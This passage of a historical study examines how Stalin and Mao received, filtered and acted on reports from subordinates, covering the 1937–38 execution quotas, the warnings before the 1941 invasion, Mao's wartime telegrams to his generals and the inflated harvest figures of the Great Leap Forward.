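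If the project is important enough, the ruler does both and need not know the cause. For a less important project, doing both would cost more than the result is worth. He then punishes some failures and abandons other projects, and subordinates sometimes shirk even when an order is sound. Let *α* be the probability that an order contains a mistake, *Q* the value of the completed project and *C* the cost of punishment. A subordinate who receives a sound order shirks with probability

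*αC* / [(1 − *α*)(*Q* − *C*)]

Suppose the project is worth 4 units and punishment costs 1. If one order in five contains a mistake, subordinates shirk on about 8 per cent of the sound orders. If two in five contain mistakes, they shirk on about 22 per cent. Mistaken orders encourage shirking because a subordinate who shirks can hide among colleagues who failed through no fault of their own.

Markevich tests this reasoning on the decisions of the party control commission's central bureau. The data cover all its decisions for six years between 1934 and 1951, and those on the high-priority defence industry for the whole period. These records can show when the commission punished or helped the officials it held responsible for a failure, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it blamed the right person, because the commission faced the same uncertainty as the ruler in the model.

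The incentive problem continued after Stalin. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2022) surveys newer research that attributes the later Soviet slowdown and collapse to the command economy's failure to give individuals adequate incentives.

### The execution quotas of 1937–38

During the terror, officials competed to report enemies as well as output. On 2 July 1937 the Politburo told regional party secretaries to register former kulaks (peasants the regime classed as rich) and criminals who had returned home from exile. It gave the secretaries five days to propose how many to shoot and how many to exile. On 30 July Ezhov, the head of the NKVD, issued Order No. 00447, which gave each region a quota. The quotas totalled about 76,000 people to be executed (the "first category") and 193,000 to be sent to camps or prison (the "second category"). Three-man boards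 called troikas passed the sentences without a normal trial.

The order forbade local NKVD chiefs to exceed their quotas but allowed them to request higher ones. The Bukovsky Archive's *1937 to 1952*, a catalogue of documents collected by the former dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, shows that both the party and the NKVD made such requests. In September 1937 the Politburo permitted the Armenian party to increase executions. On 31 January 1938 it accepted an NKVD request for higher quotas in 22 republics and regions.

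Four days later Yuly Kaganovich, the party leader in the Gorky region and a brother of Stalin's deputy, sent Stalin and Ezhov an encrypted telegram asking for more executions and arrests. On 17 February the Politburo granted an NKVD request for 30,000 more arrests in Ukraine. In May it ruled on a request from Omsk, in Siberia, to execute another 1,000 people. In July a request came by telegram from Belorussia for 2,000 more executions and 3,000 more arrests.

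Stalin also personally approved several thousand more executions in the Krasnoyarsk region, writing in pencil on a small slip of plain paper. The Bukovsky Archive lists the note under 31 December 1938, but that date is probably wrong, because the leadership had abolished the troikas in November.

The requests show that local officials did more than carry out their original instructions. By the end, troikas had sentenced roughly 387,000 people to death under Order No. 00447, about five times the first quota. Asking for more executions made an official look vigilant, and he might seem to be protecting enemies if he reported that he had run out of them. Interrogators could also produce evidence that a region needed a higher quota by forcing prisoners to name accomplices.

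Local officials made these requests within a campaign that Stalin controlled. Moscow defined the categories, set the first quotas, invited requests for higher ones and approved them. Gregory and Harrison cite archival research by Khlevniuk which found that Stalin orchestrated the terror to a surprising degree, and they note that he stopped it with a single memorandum. Citing other historians, they add that he may not have intended all its consequences.

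The NKVD does not seem to have wanted more prisoners for their labour, either. Its projections for 1938 to 1942 showed the number of camp inmates falling, just as the first victims of the terror began to arrive.

Central direction therefore best explains why the killing began and why it stopped. Local fear and ambition help explain why the totals rose so far above the first quotas. However, a catalogue of selected documents cannot show how many requests Moscow refused or which increases Moscow itself had prompted.

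The quotas also let Stalin and the Politburo settle an enormous number of cases while reading very little, because they approved a figure and local officials chose most of the victims. The centre heard something about the consequences in October 1937, when an NKVD officer in Kuibyshev wrote to Ezhov about badly functioning troikas and unburied bodies. Three months later the Politburo raised the quotas for 22 republics and regions.

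### The warnings before June 1941

Stalin received many warnings before Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, and historians have long asked whether his subordinates kept the truth from him or he refused to believe it. The surviving reports contain evidence of both.

Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, played down the evidence mainly in his conclusions. On 20 March 1941 he sent the leadership a report that described several possible German plans. One of them, an attack by three army groups towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, was close to the real plan. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most likely attack only after it had defeated Britain or made peace with it. He dismissed talk of war that spring as disinformation from British or perhaps even German intelligence. These conclusions would have reassured anyone who relied on them, even though the threat was visible in the full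 report.

Golikov had reason to be careful, because the regime had shot several of his predecessors during the terror. Stalin already believed that Hitler would avoid a war on two fronts, so it was safer to agree with him. Golikov may also have believed what he wrote, and we cannot tell from the report alone which motive mattered more.

Some of the error was probably honest. At the end of May military intelligence counted about 120 German divisions near the Soviet border and roughly as many facing Britain. The second figure was much too high, which made the concentration in the east look less decisive. German officials also spread the story that the troops in the east were part of the preparations for invading Britain. Agents reported several attack dates that passed without an attack, which made later warnings easier to dismiss.

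Stalin had his own reason for distrusting foreign warnings. In April 1941 Winston Churchill sent him one through the British ambassador, but Britain was fighting Germany almost alone and would have gained from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. Stalin could sensibly ask whether Churchill was trying to start that war. But Churchill's motive did not make the warning false, and Soviet agents were reporting similar German preparations.

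The best evidence of Stalin's own disbelief is his response to a report of 17 June, five days before the invasion. Vsevolod Merkulov, the commissar for state security, sent him the report, in which a source in the German air force headquarters said that Germany had completed its preparations and could strike at any time. Stalin wrote an obscene dismissal on it and called the source a "disinformer".

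On the night of 21 June Stalin allowed an order that put the frontier districts on alert but forbade troops to respond to provocations. He apparently still thought a limited incident was possible and feared that a Soviet reaction might start the war he wanted to postpone.

Filtering by subordinates may have strengthened Stalin's view in March, but it cannot explain his decision in June, when he rejected a direct warning. If Golikov had endorsed the evidence earlier, Stalin might have taken Merkulov's report more seriously, but he might equally have dismissed Golikov.

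### Overload, distortion and Stalin's own errors

The vehicle petitions come closest of these cases to pure overload. Three men with other large jobs relied on an adviser to shorten the papers, which removed most of the economic reasoning. More readers could have preserved that reasoning, but it is doubtful that the commission would have used it, given how much it favoured famous and well-connected petitioners.

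The ministries' easy targets and the tank factory's reports were cases of distortion. Stalin could have read every figure and still been misled, because the people who knew the truth had reasons to hide it. He needed informants with different interests, and Gosplan and the control commission gave him some. These informants worked best when they could check a result against something other than the ministry's or factory's own report.

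Stalin's own choices did more to produce the unfinished plans, the execution quotas and the failure of June 1941. He left plans unfinished because he wanted to be free to change them, and he used quotas to carry out a policy he wanted. Local officials enlarged the terror, and Golikov's conclusions made the danger of invasion look smaller, but Stalin made the final decision in both cases.

Stalin's choices also made later distortion more likely. Planners learned from the 1929 purge of Gosplan to avoid unwelcome forecasts, and the execution of intelligence chiefs gave Golikov a reason to agree with Stalin. Stalin could not have corrected this by working longer hours, because officials had learned from how he treated their colleagues.

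## Mao's telegrams to his commanders, 1946–1953

Mao directed two large wars mainly by telegram. The first was the civil war against Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, which became full-scale in the summer of 1946. The Communists had won it on the mainland by the end of 1949. The second was the Korean War, in which Chinese troops fought from October 1950 until the armistice of July 1953. Mao usually wrote in the name of the Central Military Commission, the party's military command, which he chaired. Many of his exchanges with his generals have been published with their dates, so historians can follow some decisions from a general's proposal to the result of the battle.

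### How many telegrams Mao wrote

Historians have no register of Mao's telegrams like the numbered series of GKO decrees that Soviet officials kept. Popular Chinese accounts often credit him with 408 telegrams from Xibaipo, a village in north China where he had his headquarters from late May 1948 until 23 March 1949 (Li and Zhang 2021, *Xibaipo*). They attribute 197 to the three campaigns that broke the Nationalist armies between September 1948 and January 1949. He was in the village for about 300 days, so 408 telegrams is about 1.4 a day. The 197 telegrams over the 142 days of the campaigns give the same rate.

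These accounts rarely explain who counted or whether the totals include telegrams drafted by staff officers, so 1.4 a day is only a rough guide. Mao probably wrote most of the important ones. Chen Dong's *How Mao Zedong Summarized the Experience of Revolutionary War* quotes a statement that Mao generally drafted the party's important telegrams himself. Editors also note that some printed texts come from his manuscripts.

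One of these is a cable Mao sent to Stalin on 25 October 1949, which forwarded a report from army officers in Xinjiang, in China's far west, in a few sentences. In a simple total, it would count the same as a nine-point order to his commander in Korea. Mao often forwarded a subordinate's report to every army with a line of approval, which took him little time but could change what all of them did.

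Editors also count in different units. The collected military writings of Su Yu, one of Mao's best generals, contain 65 items according to the editors' note (1987), but some items are sets of telegrams, and counting each text separately gives 150. The editors had gathered more than a thousand of Su's wartime papers, and many others were lost as his headquarters moved.

Newer editions have made more of Mao's texts available. Hearst and Fewsmith (2023), in *Mao's Road to Power*, translate his writings from August 1945 to June 1947. A further volume continues to October 1949, with 844 pages for 28 months, or about a page a day. In 2010, Chinese editors published a collection of Mao's military manuscripts from 1949 onward. All of these are selections, so none shows how much he wrote in total.

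No total for Korea is as widely quoted as the one for Xibaipo. The numbers on Mao's telegrams to Stalin are a misleading guide to how many he sent, because they probably cover everything sent from Beijing through the Soviet General Staff's cipher service, which carried his telegrams to Moscow. Those of 15, 26 and 28 January 1951 are numbered 260, 449 and 478. The series grew by about 17 a day if it began on 1 January.

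### From the front to Mao and back

An exchange began with a report from an army headquarters. Clerks there turned each Chinese character into digits and enciphered them, an operator sent the result by radio, and clerks at Mao's headquarters turned the message back into characters. Staff officers brought the text to Mao and a few colleagues, among them Zhou Enlai. Mao drafted a reply, which clerks and operators sent back the same way.

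By the autumn of 1948 the Communist armies south of the Great Wall had more than 6,200 signals staff and 807 radio stations for exchanging telegrams. The military headquarters at Xibaipo was tiny, and guides there say it had a telephone, two maps and three sets of tables and chairs.

The dates on the telegrams show how long a general waited for an answer. The 1948 dates come from *Was Mao Zedong's Strategic Decision the Wisest?* (Xiao Yu, 2009), a study of Mao's dispute with Lin Biao, who commanded in Manchuria. The dates for Korea, where Peng Dehuai commanded, come from copies that Mao sent to Stalin.

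| General's telegram | Proposal or subject | Mao's answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, 18 April 1948 | Attack Changchun first | Reluctantly agreed | 4 days |
| Lin, 5 June 1948 | Besiege Changchun for three to four months | Largely agreed | 2 days |
| Lin, 22 July 1948 | Besiege Datong, in north China | Refused | 8 days |
| Lin, 2 October 1948 | Turn back from Jinzhou to Changchun | Refused | 1 day |
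| Peng, 27 January 1951 | Withdraw 15–30 km and support a ceasefire | Refused | 19 hours |
| Peng, 22 January 1952 | Aid for North Korea | Replied | 13 days |

The gaps between the commanders' telegrams and Mao's replies include coding and transmission as well as the time Mao took to decide. They depended more on urgency than on distance, since he answered Peng's proposal to withdraw faster than any of Lin's. Nineteen hours was still long enough for a front to move, and the reply then had to be sent, decoded and turned into orders for troops on foot.

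### The reporting rules of January 1948

Generals normally sought approval before a major campaign, but they had often moved without orders or without waiting for a reply. To stop this, Mao issued a directive on 7 January 1948, *On Setting Up a System of Reports*. In it he complained that some regional leaders neither asked for instructions nor reported afterwards, or did so only on technical points. As a result, the centre did not know enough about their main policies, and some of the resulting mistakes could not be corrected.

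The secretary of each regional bureau or sub-bureau of the Central Committee now had to telegraph a report every two months, early in each odd-numbered month. He had to write the report himself rather than leave it to assistants. It had to cover military affairs, land reform, the economy, party work and propaganda in about a thousand words, and no more than two thousand except in special cases. If he could not fit everything in, he could send two reports or treat some subjects briefly and return to them in the next one.

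Army commanders already sent monthly figures for losses, ammunition and strength. Mao now also required them to report every two months on subjects such as discipline, morale, tactics and the treatment of captives. The head of the army's political department drafted the political part, the commander and the political commissar corrected it, and all three signed. During heavy fighting, a report could be a few days late if the reasons were given.

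The rules took little of Mao's time. If fifteen leaders each sent a thousand words every two months, he would have had about 250 words a day to read, or twice that if they all wrote to the limit. Mao wanted more matters referred to him, at least on policy, whereas the Soviet resolution of April 1931 was meant to limit referral. He controlled the load by requiring short reports.

Requiring the leaders to write their own reports, rather than have an assistant compile a list of achievements, also revealed what each leader thought important, because he had to choose what to fit into a thousand words. He could still leave out a problem, but he was personally responsible for the omission. According to Chen, the party leadership was fighting a habit of "reporting only good news and not bad", and Mao wanted reports that included weaknesses and errors.

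Mao followed the first directive with supplementary rules in March and more detailed ones in August, listing what commanders had to clear in advance and what they could report later. He also circulated the Northeast Bureau's account of how it had carried out the system, with the centre's reply. That Mao had to repeat and expand the rules suggests that compliance was patchy in the first months. He tightened control further in 1953 with a rule on documents issued in the centre's name.

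Mao's own telegrams covered tactical details as well as strategy. In June 1946 he told every brigade and regiment to form demolition units and stockpile explosives, and he wanted the armies to learn from miners how to use the explosives. Two years later he asked Lin's army whether it was practising tunnelling and small-group assaults. Chen acknowledges that Mao and his colleagues could not guide every detail this way, and reports that they also ordered units to review their own mistakes between battles.

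### Lin Biao and the attack on Jinzhou

In February 1948 Mao and Lin agreed to trap the Nationalist armies in the northeast and destroy them one at a time, but they disagreed about where to start. Mao wanted to attack Jinzhou first, because it was on the railway to the rest of China and taking it would close the overland exit. Lin preferred Changchun, which was further north and closer to most of his troops, and argued in April that his men lacked the food, ammunition and clothing for a march south.

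Mao let Lin attack on 24 May, but the attack failed and Lin's troops suffered more than 2,000 casualties in a day. Lin then proposed the long siege of Changchun, in which very many civilians starved, and Mao again agreed. Mao lost patience in the summer. He rejected the Datong plan, and on 12 August he called the northeastern leaders' reading of the enemy "very rash". Lin gave way, and from 10 September his main force moved towards Jinzhou by night.

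On 28 September Mao estimated that the Nationalists in Shenyang would first rescue the Changchun garrison and then march to Jinzhou, which would take them about twenty days. Chiang instead wanted to relieve Jinzhou directly, and by 2 October he had flown to Shenyang to organise two relief forces of eleven divisions each, one from each side. That day Lin learned that new troops were landing at Huludao, close to Jinzhou. He said he had prepared dinner for one table of guests and two had come, and he suggested going back to Changchun.

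Mao replied on 3 October with an order to take Jinzhou quickly and not change the plan again. He reminded Lin that Lin had twice before "not dared" to fight. In Xiao's account, Lin decided to continue after this rebuke, and after his political commissar, Luo Ronghuan, had argued with him. In the usual Chinese chronology, Luo had persuaded Lin by that morning, but the news had not reached Mao when he wrote. If so, Lin had already decided to continue when Mao wrote the most famous order of the campaign.

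Lin's men held the relief force at the village of Tashan from 10 to 15 October, and Jinzhou fell on the 15th. According to Mao's *Selected Works*, the Nationalists lost 470,000 men in the campaign. In the headnote to *The Concept of Operations for the Liaohsi-Shenyang Campaign* (1948), the editors credit Mao with a concept that was "fully carried out", and they make almost the same claim for his telegram on the Beijing–Tianjin campaign. They were preparing an official edition while Mao ruled, so they had a strong reason to credit him.

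Xiao thinks Mao took an unnecessary gamble and was lucky. Eight Communist divisions at Tashan faced eleven Nationalist divisions with naval and air support. The Nationalists shelled the defences for only half an hour before their first assault, and their best division rested for a day on arrival, which gave the defenders time to rebuild. Xiao also points out that the Nationalists could have left by sea through Yingkou, as some of them later did, so taking Jinzhou did not completely cut off their retreat.

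Xiao's evidence shows how close the battle was, but it doesn't show that Lin's alternatives were better. Lin had already tried to storm Changchun and failed, and nobody tested his plan for Datong. Mao did misjudge the enemy's next move from a distance, and Mao's plan survived because Lin's troops held a position that Mao's estimate had given them no urgent reason to hold.

### Su Yu and the Huaihai campaign

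Su Yu changed Mao's mind. In January 1948 Mao ordered him to prepare to take three columns, each the size of an army corps, across the Yangtze and draw Nationalist troops south. Su made preparations, but on 18 April he telegraphed that the columns should stay north of the river for the time being. He expected to lose many men on a long march without a base, and he doubted Chiang would send his best units after the columns. He thought the same troops could win larger battles on the central plains.

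Mao called Su to headquarters and heard his argument in person. In early May the leaders agreed to postpone the crossing for some months. In June Su's troops took Kaifeng, which was early evidence that he had been right.

Su also proposed the Huaihai campaign that followed. *Moving the Enemy*, Bjorge's (2003) US Army study of the campaign, credits him with both the original idea and the formal proposal, which he made in September as his army captured Jinan. Mao approved it within about a day. Su's own editors more cautiously describe him as creatively carrying out the strategic intentions of Mao and the party centre, so Chinese editions may understate how much Mao's generals originated.

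On 11 October Mao sent Su and the other commanders *The Concept of Operations for the Huai-Hai Campaign* (1948), which opens with "a few points for your consideration". Despite this consultative tone, he set the main task of the first stage, destroying Huang Baitao's army, and named a string of towns and railway stations to capture.

Once the fighting started, Mao loosened his control. On 7 November he approved the plan of attack, told the commanders to use their own judgement in carrying it out rather than ask about everything, and requested a report every one to three days. On 24 November he agreed to their proposal to attack a second Nationalist army. He added that in an emergency the leaders on the spot, Liu Bocheng, Chen Yi and Deng Xiaoping, should act without asking him.

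The commanders used this freedom to enlarge the campaign. According to Bjorge, its objectives expanded during November, beginning with Su's analysis of the situation, and the generals debated alternatives. On 30 December Mao told Stalin that the successes were much greater than he had expected. The Communists had disposed of 35 divisions, four of which had changed sides, and had surrounded another 19. He thought two more weeks would be enough, and the last of the surrounded divisions collapsed on 10 January. The official count of Nationalist losses was more than 555,000.

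Mao let his generals surround an army on their own authority, but he did not give them the same freedom in politics. In a telegram to the Huaihai front committee and others, he forbade subordinates to state positions in public without permission and required approval even for talks with sympathetic journalists. Like Stalin, he chose which matters to keep for himself.

### Peng Dehuai in Korea

Peng's troops began their third offensive in Korea on 31 December 1950 and took Seoul on 4 January. That day Peng still planned to push south of the Han River to seize Gimpo airport and give the enemy no time to regroup. He halted on 8 January because his men were exhausted and short of supplies. The North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, and Soviet representatives wanted him to keep going.

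At first Mao took Peng's side. In his order of 14 January, in *Telegram from Mao Zedong to I.V. Stalin* (1951), he planned two to three months of rest before a decisive spring offensive and told the Chinese and Koreans to be patient, though he allowed that events might force a single operation in February. The common account, in which Mao simply drove a reluctant Peng forward after Seoul, leaves this out.

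Peng spent 16 to 18 January with Kim and reported to Mao on the 19th that the Koreans accepted a two-month halt. One of Kim's colleagues, Pak Hon-yong, agreed only after Peng had explained the risks a second time. Mao wanted about fifteen Korean divisions of 10,000 to 15,000 men, but Peng wrote that he expected them to average 7,000. He added that the Koreans had refused his suggestion to fill the ranks with 20,000 South Korean prisoners, and that there was just enough food for the troops and no help for refugees.

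United Nations forces attacked on 25 January, ending the Chinese troops' rest. Peng telegraphed Mao at midnight on the 27th. He had told all his armies to prepare for battle, but he proposed withdrawing 15 to 30 kilometres and publicly supporting a temporary ceasefire. Mao replied at seven o'clock the next evening, rejecting both ideas because he thought the enemy would use a ceasefire to threaten Seoul and negotiate from strength.

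Mao ordered a fourth offensive instead. Peng was to hold Seoul and Incheon, break through near Wonju, destroy 20,000 to 30,000 enemy troops and advance to a line between Daejeon and Andong, well to the south. Mao suggested dividing the force into two waves, each carrying dry rations for five days, so that the operation could last ten to twelve days. He asked for Peng's opinion on the two waves, but told him that a meeting of the high command had to deal only with preparing the attack.

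In the same telegram Mao conceded that the troops had received no reinforcements and that transport was inadequate, but he went ahead with the operation anyway. After sending Peng the order, he sent Stalin a copy and asked whether the operation was advisable given the international situation.

Peng attacked in February. His troops broke several South Korean units near Hoengsong but failed to take Chipyong-ni from a much smaller American and French force, and they stopped far short of the line Mao had set. In late February Peng went to Beijing to explain the army's condition to Mao in person, and Mao accepted that victory might have to come slowly. United Nations forces retook Seoul in mid-March.

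Mao and Peng nevertheless launched another large offensive in April, which failed with heavy losses. In a passage quoted by the historian Stanley Sandler, Mao afterwards cabled Peng that their enveloping attacks had not completely destroyed even one American regiment. In *Telegram from (Stalin) to Mao Zedong, via Krasovsky*, Stalin (1951) agreed with Mao on 5 June that they should not hurry the war. By August, Beijing was restraining its commanders rather than pressing them to attack. *1951 Meetings*, a compilation of party records, lists a telegram in which the Military Commission told the commanders in Korea to reconsider their plans for a sixth campaign.

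The armistice talks added negotiators' reports to Mao's work. On 10 July 1951, the day the talks opened, he received four telegrams from Li Kenong, who directed the Chinese negotiators, and forwarded all four to Stalin. Li alone had sent almost three times as many telegrams that day as Mao had sent on an average day at Xibaipo.

### Why the method worked less well in Korea

Some of this evidence suggests that Mao's close direction worked in the civil war because his generals could object. The best example is Su, whose objection prevented a risky march and led to a much larger victory. Jinzhou fits this explanation badly, since Mao overruled Lin there and still won, partly because the Nationalists attacked Tashan so poorly.

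Peng had told Mao about the shortages in Korea, and Mao refused his request within a day. Faster radio would not have changed that answer, so slow communication does not explain the failure there. But from Beijing, Mao could not judge well how much American firepower and supply would matter to troops who had to carry their own food.

Mao's confidence in his soldiers helps explain the targets he set for them. In September 1948 he set a target of destroying 115 Nationalist brigades in a year and divided it among his armies. Xiao compares this to the production targets of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's later campaign for rapid economic growth. The armies exceeded Mao's expectations that winter. In January 1951, during the Korean War, he again set a number of enemy troops to destroy before he knew whether his men could do it. The historian Shu Guang Zhang calls this outlook "military romanticism",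 a belief that soldiers' will could make up for inferior weapons.

Mao also had political reasons to fight on, since he wanted to hold Seoul before any negotiations. Peng objected on military grounds, which did not address this aim. Su had been in a stronger position in 1948 because he offered another way to reach Mao's goal and had time to explain it in person before anyone was committed.

Lin, Su and Peng each told Mao that one of his plans was wrong, and he left all three in command. Stalin's planners and intelligence chiefs had reasons to avoid unwelcome conclusions that Mao's generals did not yet have, and Peng's reports in January 1951 were frank about how weak his forces were.

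## Mao's papers and the reports that reached him, 1953–1962

On 19 May 1953, Mao ruled that staff could send out documents and telegrams in the Central Committee's name only after he had gone over them, "otherwise they are invalid" (Mao 1953). The order was printed as *Liu Shao-chi and Yang Shang-kun Criticized for Breach of Discipline*. Liu Shaoqi was his senior deputy in the party, and Yang Shangkun ran the General Office, which handled the leaders' papers. Resolutions of central meetings had gone out several times without Mao reading them, which he called a breach of discipline. He wanted a check of everything sent since the previous August to find out how much he had not seen.

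In January 1953 the government introduced a new tax system. Mao complained that he had learned of it from the newspapers and did not understand much of what he read. On 22 May he chaired an enlarged meeting of the Secretariat that discussed how to issue documents in the centre's name, according to commonprogram.science's *1953 Meetings*.

The order gave Mao a veto over central policy but no extra time to use it. Earlier that year he had also begun a campaign against the "five excesses", which included too many meetings and too many documents and forms. According to a 2021 Chinese party-history reader, he directed the campaign himself. The check he ordered in May left out documents issued while he was ill or on tour, so central business evidently went on without him then.

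### How written instructions worked

Mao gave many of his orders by writing on other people's reports. China Media Project's *Written Comments* explains that such an instruction (*pishi*) conveys the leader's attitude to a matter, and may also approve a course of action and name the officials who should handle it. A leader who had nothing to add could draw a circle round his name to show he had seen the paper. If he wrote a comment, the General Office copied it with the report to the people he named.

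Mao could turn one county's report into a model for the whole country by adding a two-line comment, as with the reports he had forwarded to his armies during the civil war. But he usually chose from papers that somebody had already decided to send him, and officials had to interpret brief comments on subjects he might not have studied.

Party historians first printed Mao's manuscripts from after 1949 in 13 volumes for internal use. The public edition of 2023 has 20 volumes, 1,069 additional texts and 7.57 million characters, according to Xinhua's *《建国以来毛泽东文稿》(1-20册)、《毛泽东年谱》(1-9卷)出版发行* (2023). That averages about 770 characters, roughly a printed page, for each day of the 27 years he ruled, though the total probably includes the editors' notes. A historian who searched the older volumes for Mao's reply to a warning could not have known that more than a thousand texts were missing.

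Mao commented on a wide range of subjects. A Chinese collection of his writings from before the Cultural Revolution lists comments from the first three months of 1960 on industrial production in seven provinces and cities, village canteens in Guizhou, technical innovation in the steel city of Anshan, a conference in Shandong and a quarrel involving Egypt's president. In most of the domestic items, he was commenting on reports from provinces, cities or enterprises.

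### The planning papers Mao refused to read

Mao gave economic plans much less attention. At a meeting of central and provincial leaders in Nanning, southern China, in January 1958, he told the economic officials that he had not read their documents for two years and did not expect to read them that year either (*Talks At The Nanning Conference*, Mao 1958). He said the Politburo had become a "voting machine" because they brought it finished papers that it had to pass. "Ten minutes before the conference opens, the document is produced", he complained. He added that most Politburo members were "red but not expert", meaning politically reliable but without technical knowledge.

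The text comes from a collection that Red Guards printed in 1969, so the wording may not be exact. Mao also admitted to exaggerating in the same talks. But the complaint is specific, and it resembles what happened in the Soviet Politburo, where the people who drafted a document largely determined its content.

Mao wanted the planners to bring him rough ideas early and explain their reasons, in a "steady drizzle" instead of a "heavy downpour". This would have given him more influence, since he could have changed a plan before the ministries agreed on it. It would also have given him more to decide, because he would have had to follow a plan through several drafts.

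Mao described leaving papers unread as "passive resistance", so lack of time does not seem to have been his main reason. He had written "will not read" on a June 1956 newspaper editorial that warned against hasty growth, and he later asked why he should read something that attacked him. Yet he had twice read a report from Hong'an county on its officials' experimental plots, and he urged everyone else to read it.

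The planners and Mao disagreed about policy. In 1956 Zhou Enlai, who headed the government, and Chen Yun, its leading economic specialist, had cut investment because the country was running short of materials and money. Mao said at Nanning that opposing "bold advances" had discouraged 600 million people, and asked officials to stop using the phrase. He was demanding to hear more from the planners while making it dangerous for them to tell him the economy could not grow as fast as he wanted.

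Over the following months, Zhou and Chen Yun criticised themselves for their caution. Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun, in *China's Road to Disaster*, describe how Mao took control of economic policy from them and how quickly other leaders adjusted to what he seemed to want. Roderick MacFarquhar, in *The Origins of the Cultural Revolution*, also gives Mao the central role but stresses that he had willing allies, above all Liu Shaoqi. The two accounts are compatible, since colleagues would have stopped objecting whether they agreed with Mao or feared him.

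Mao replaced the planners' procedure with one that brought him less criticism. In June 1958 he ruled that the Politburo would set policy and the party Secretariat would arrange the details, which left the government mainly to carry out their decisions. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports that he also cut the Politburo Standing Committee's meetings from two a week to six a year. He preferred to travel and meet provincial party secretaries, who had more to gain from promising growth than the planners did.

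### Rising targets and false harvests

The Great Leap Forward was Mao's attempt to raise industrial and farm output within a few years by mobilising the population. His Sixty Points on Working Methods of 31 January 1958, printed in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, describes how its targets were to be set. The central authorities were to have two plans, a published one that they had to fulfil and a higher one that they hoped to fulfil. The higher plan became the compulsory minimum for the provinces, which added a still higher plan of their own.

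Suppose the centre must produce 100 units and hopes for 110. A province takes 110 as its minimum and hopes for 121, and a county takes 121 as its minimum and hopes for 133. The county's compulsory minimum is now about a fifth above the published national plan, and its hoped-for figure is a third above, although there are no new fields or furnaces. Soviet ministries had also set their factories harder targets than the ones they promised Moscow, but they did it to protect themselves, whereas Chinese provincial leaders announced higher figures to win approval.

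The steel target for 1958 rose from 6.2 million tons in February to 10.7 million in August, double the 1957 output. Villagers left the fields to feed small furnaces, whose iron was often useless. Mao could see the rising totals, but he had pushed aside the officials whose job was to ask where the ore, fuel and labour would come from.

Reported farm yields rose even faster. Local officials called their record harvests "satellites", after Sputnik. In September a county in Guangxi announced a rice yield of more than 130,000 *jin* per *mu* (a *jin* is half a kilogram and a *mu* a fifteenth of a hectare). At Nanning, Mao had put the old southern yield at 200 to 300 *jin* per *mu*. Villagers produced such records by moving ripe plants from many fields into one before the inspectors came.

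Officials also had a recent reason to be afraid. In 1957 and 1958 the party branded nearly half a million people "rightists", and criticism of its grain purchases was one of the main grounds. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) tests whether this purge affected what local officials did next. It compares the number of victims in 1,389 counties, taken from local histories, with grain and death figures for 1954 to 1961.

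Counties with more victims were more likely to have a record yield reported in the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak. The evidence on grain is stronger. An increase from 55 victims to 226 raised the likelihood that the state left villagers less than a basic ration by 11 percentage points, and raised famine mortality by about 8 per cent. Two earlier campaigns of repression, unrelated to grain policy, showed no such relationship.

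He and Wu also compared counties on either side of the civil-war front line. Places the Communists had taken later had more victims in 1957 and more deaths in 1960. That supports their explanation, although those places also had more officials from the old Nationalist government, who may have had other reasons to prove their loyalty.

The exaggerations mattered because the state based its demands for grain on them. He and Wu explain that the centre told officials to collect 80 to 90 per cent of the surplus, the grain left after villagers had kept enough for food, seed and animals. For example, a county that harvested 100,000 tons and needed 80,000 would have a surplus of 20,000. If it reported its harvest truthfully, the state would take 80 per cent of that surplus, or 16,000 tons, and the county would keep 84,000. If it reported 140,000, its surplus on paper would be 60,000. The state would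 take 48,000, and the county would keep 52,000, which is 28,000 less than it needed.

The leaders announced a grain harvest of 375 million tons for 1958, 88 per cent above the true figure of about 200 million. Reported output for 1959 was 59 per cent too high. They believed the country had more grain than it could eat, so they let the area sown with grain fall by about 9 per cent in 1959. Between 1957 and 1959 output fell by 13 per cent while the amount the state took rose by 40 per cent.

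Mao could miss even large changes in the countryside. In *Speech At The Sixth Plenum Of The Eighth Central Committee* (Mao 1958), he said that the people's communes, which merged many villages into one unit, had appeared in Henan province in April but the leadership had not discovered them until August. The leaders adopted them nationwide within weeks, before anyone could know how they would work through a winter.

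### Mao's ways round the hierarchy

Mao knew that officials misled him, and for years he had tried to get reports by other routes. In 1955 he arranged for his guard unit to recruit soldiers from many prefectures. He asked them to find out, when they went home on leave, how the villagers were eating and what they thought of the local cadres (party and government officials). He read the soldiers' reports and corrected their writing.

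Mao also sent his secretaries to investigate, but they could return from the same province with opposite conclusions. In the autumn of 1958 Chen Boda visited a famous commune in Henan and came back eager to abolish buying and selling. Tian Jiaying and the journalist Wu Lengxi went to other parts of Henan and returned with doubts about the communes. Mao rejected Chen's idea, so this time the investigations helped him correct a policy.

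Internal news bulletins gave Mao a third source of information. Wang's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* explains that journalists and researchers wrote them for senior officials only, and that they reached the leaders directly, without passing up through each level of government. Reporters could therefore describe hunger that no newspaper would report. But they still depended on local party committees for access, and a reporter could be labeled a "rightist" like anyone else.

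Mao learned a good deal from these sources and from ordinary official reports. In November 1958 he circulated a report on deaths from hunger and disease in Yunnan province, with a comment titled "A lesson". In April 1959 he read that 25.2 million people in 15 provinces were short of food. He called this a big problem and had the papers flown to the provincial party secretaries. He was now relying on these secretaries to find and feed the hungry, though some of them had been demanding the impossible harvests.

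Mao also wrote to the people below them, in a letter of 29 April 1959 addressed to officials at six levels, from provinces down to the production teams that worked the fields. He told the teams to ignore the targets set by their superiors and promise only what they could grow. Where the previous year's yield had been 300 *jin*, he wrote, another 100 or 200 would be very good, and talk of 800 or 1,000 was boasting. He blamed much of the lying on pressure from higher officials.

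The letter could do little unless those officials stopped applying the pressure, because a team leader could not easily follow it against the orders of a commune secretary who controlled his food. In Sichuan, by several accounts, the provincial leader Li Jingquan played the letter down and kept insisting on methods such as very dense planting. Tian Jiaying, who was investigating a Sichuan commune at the time, clashed with Li.

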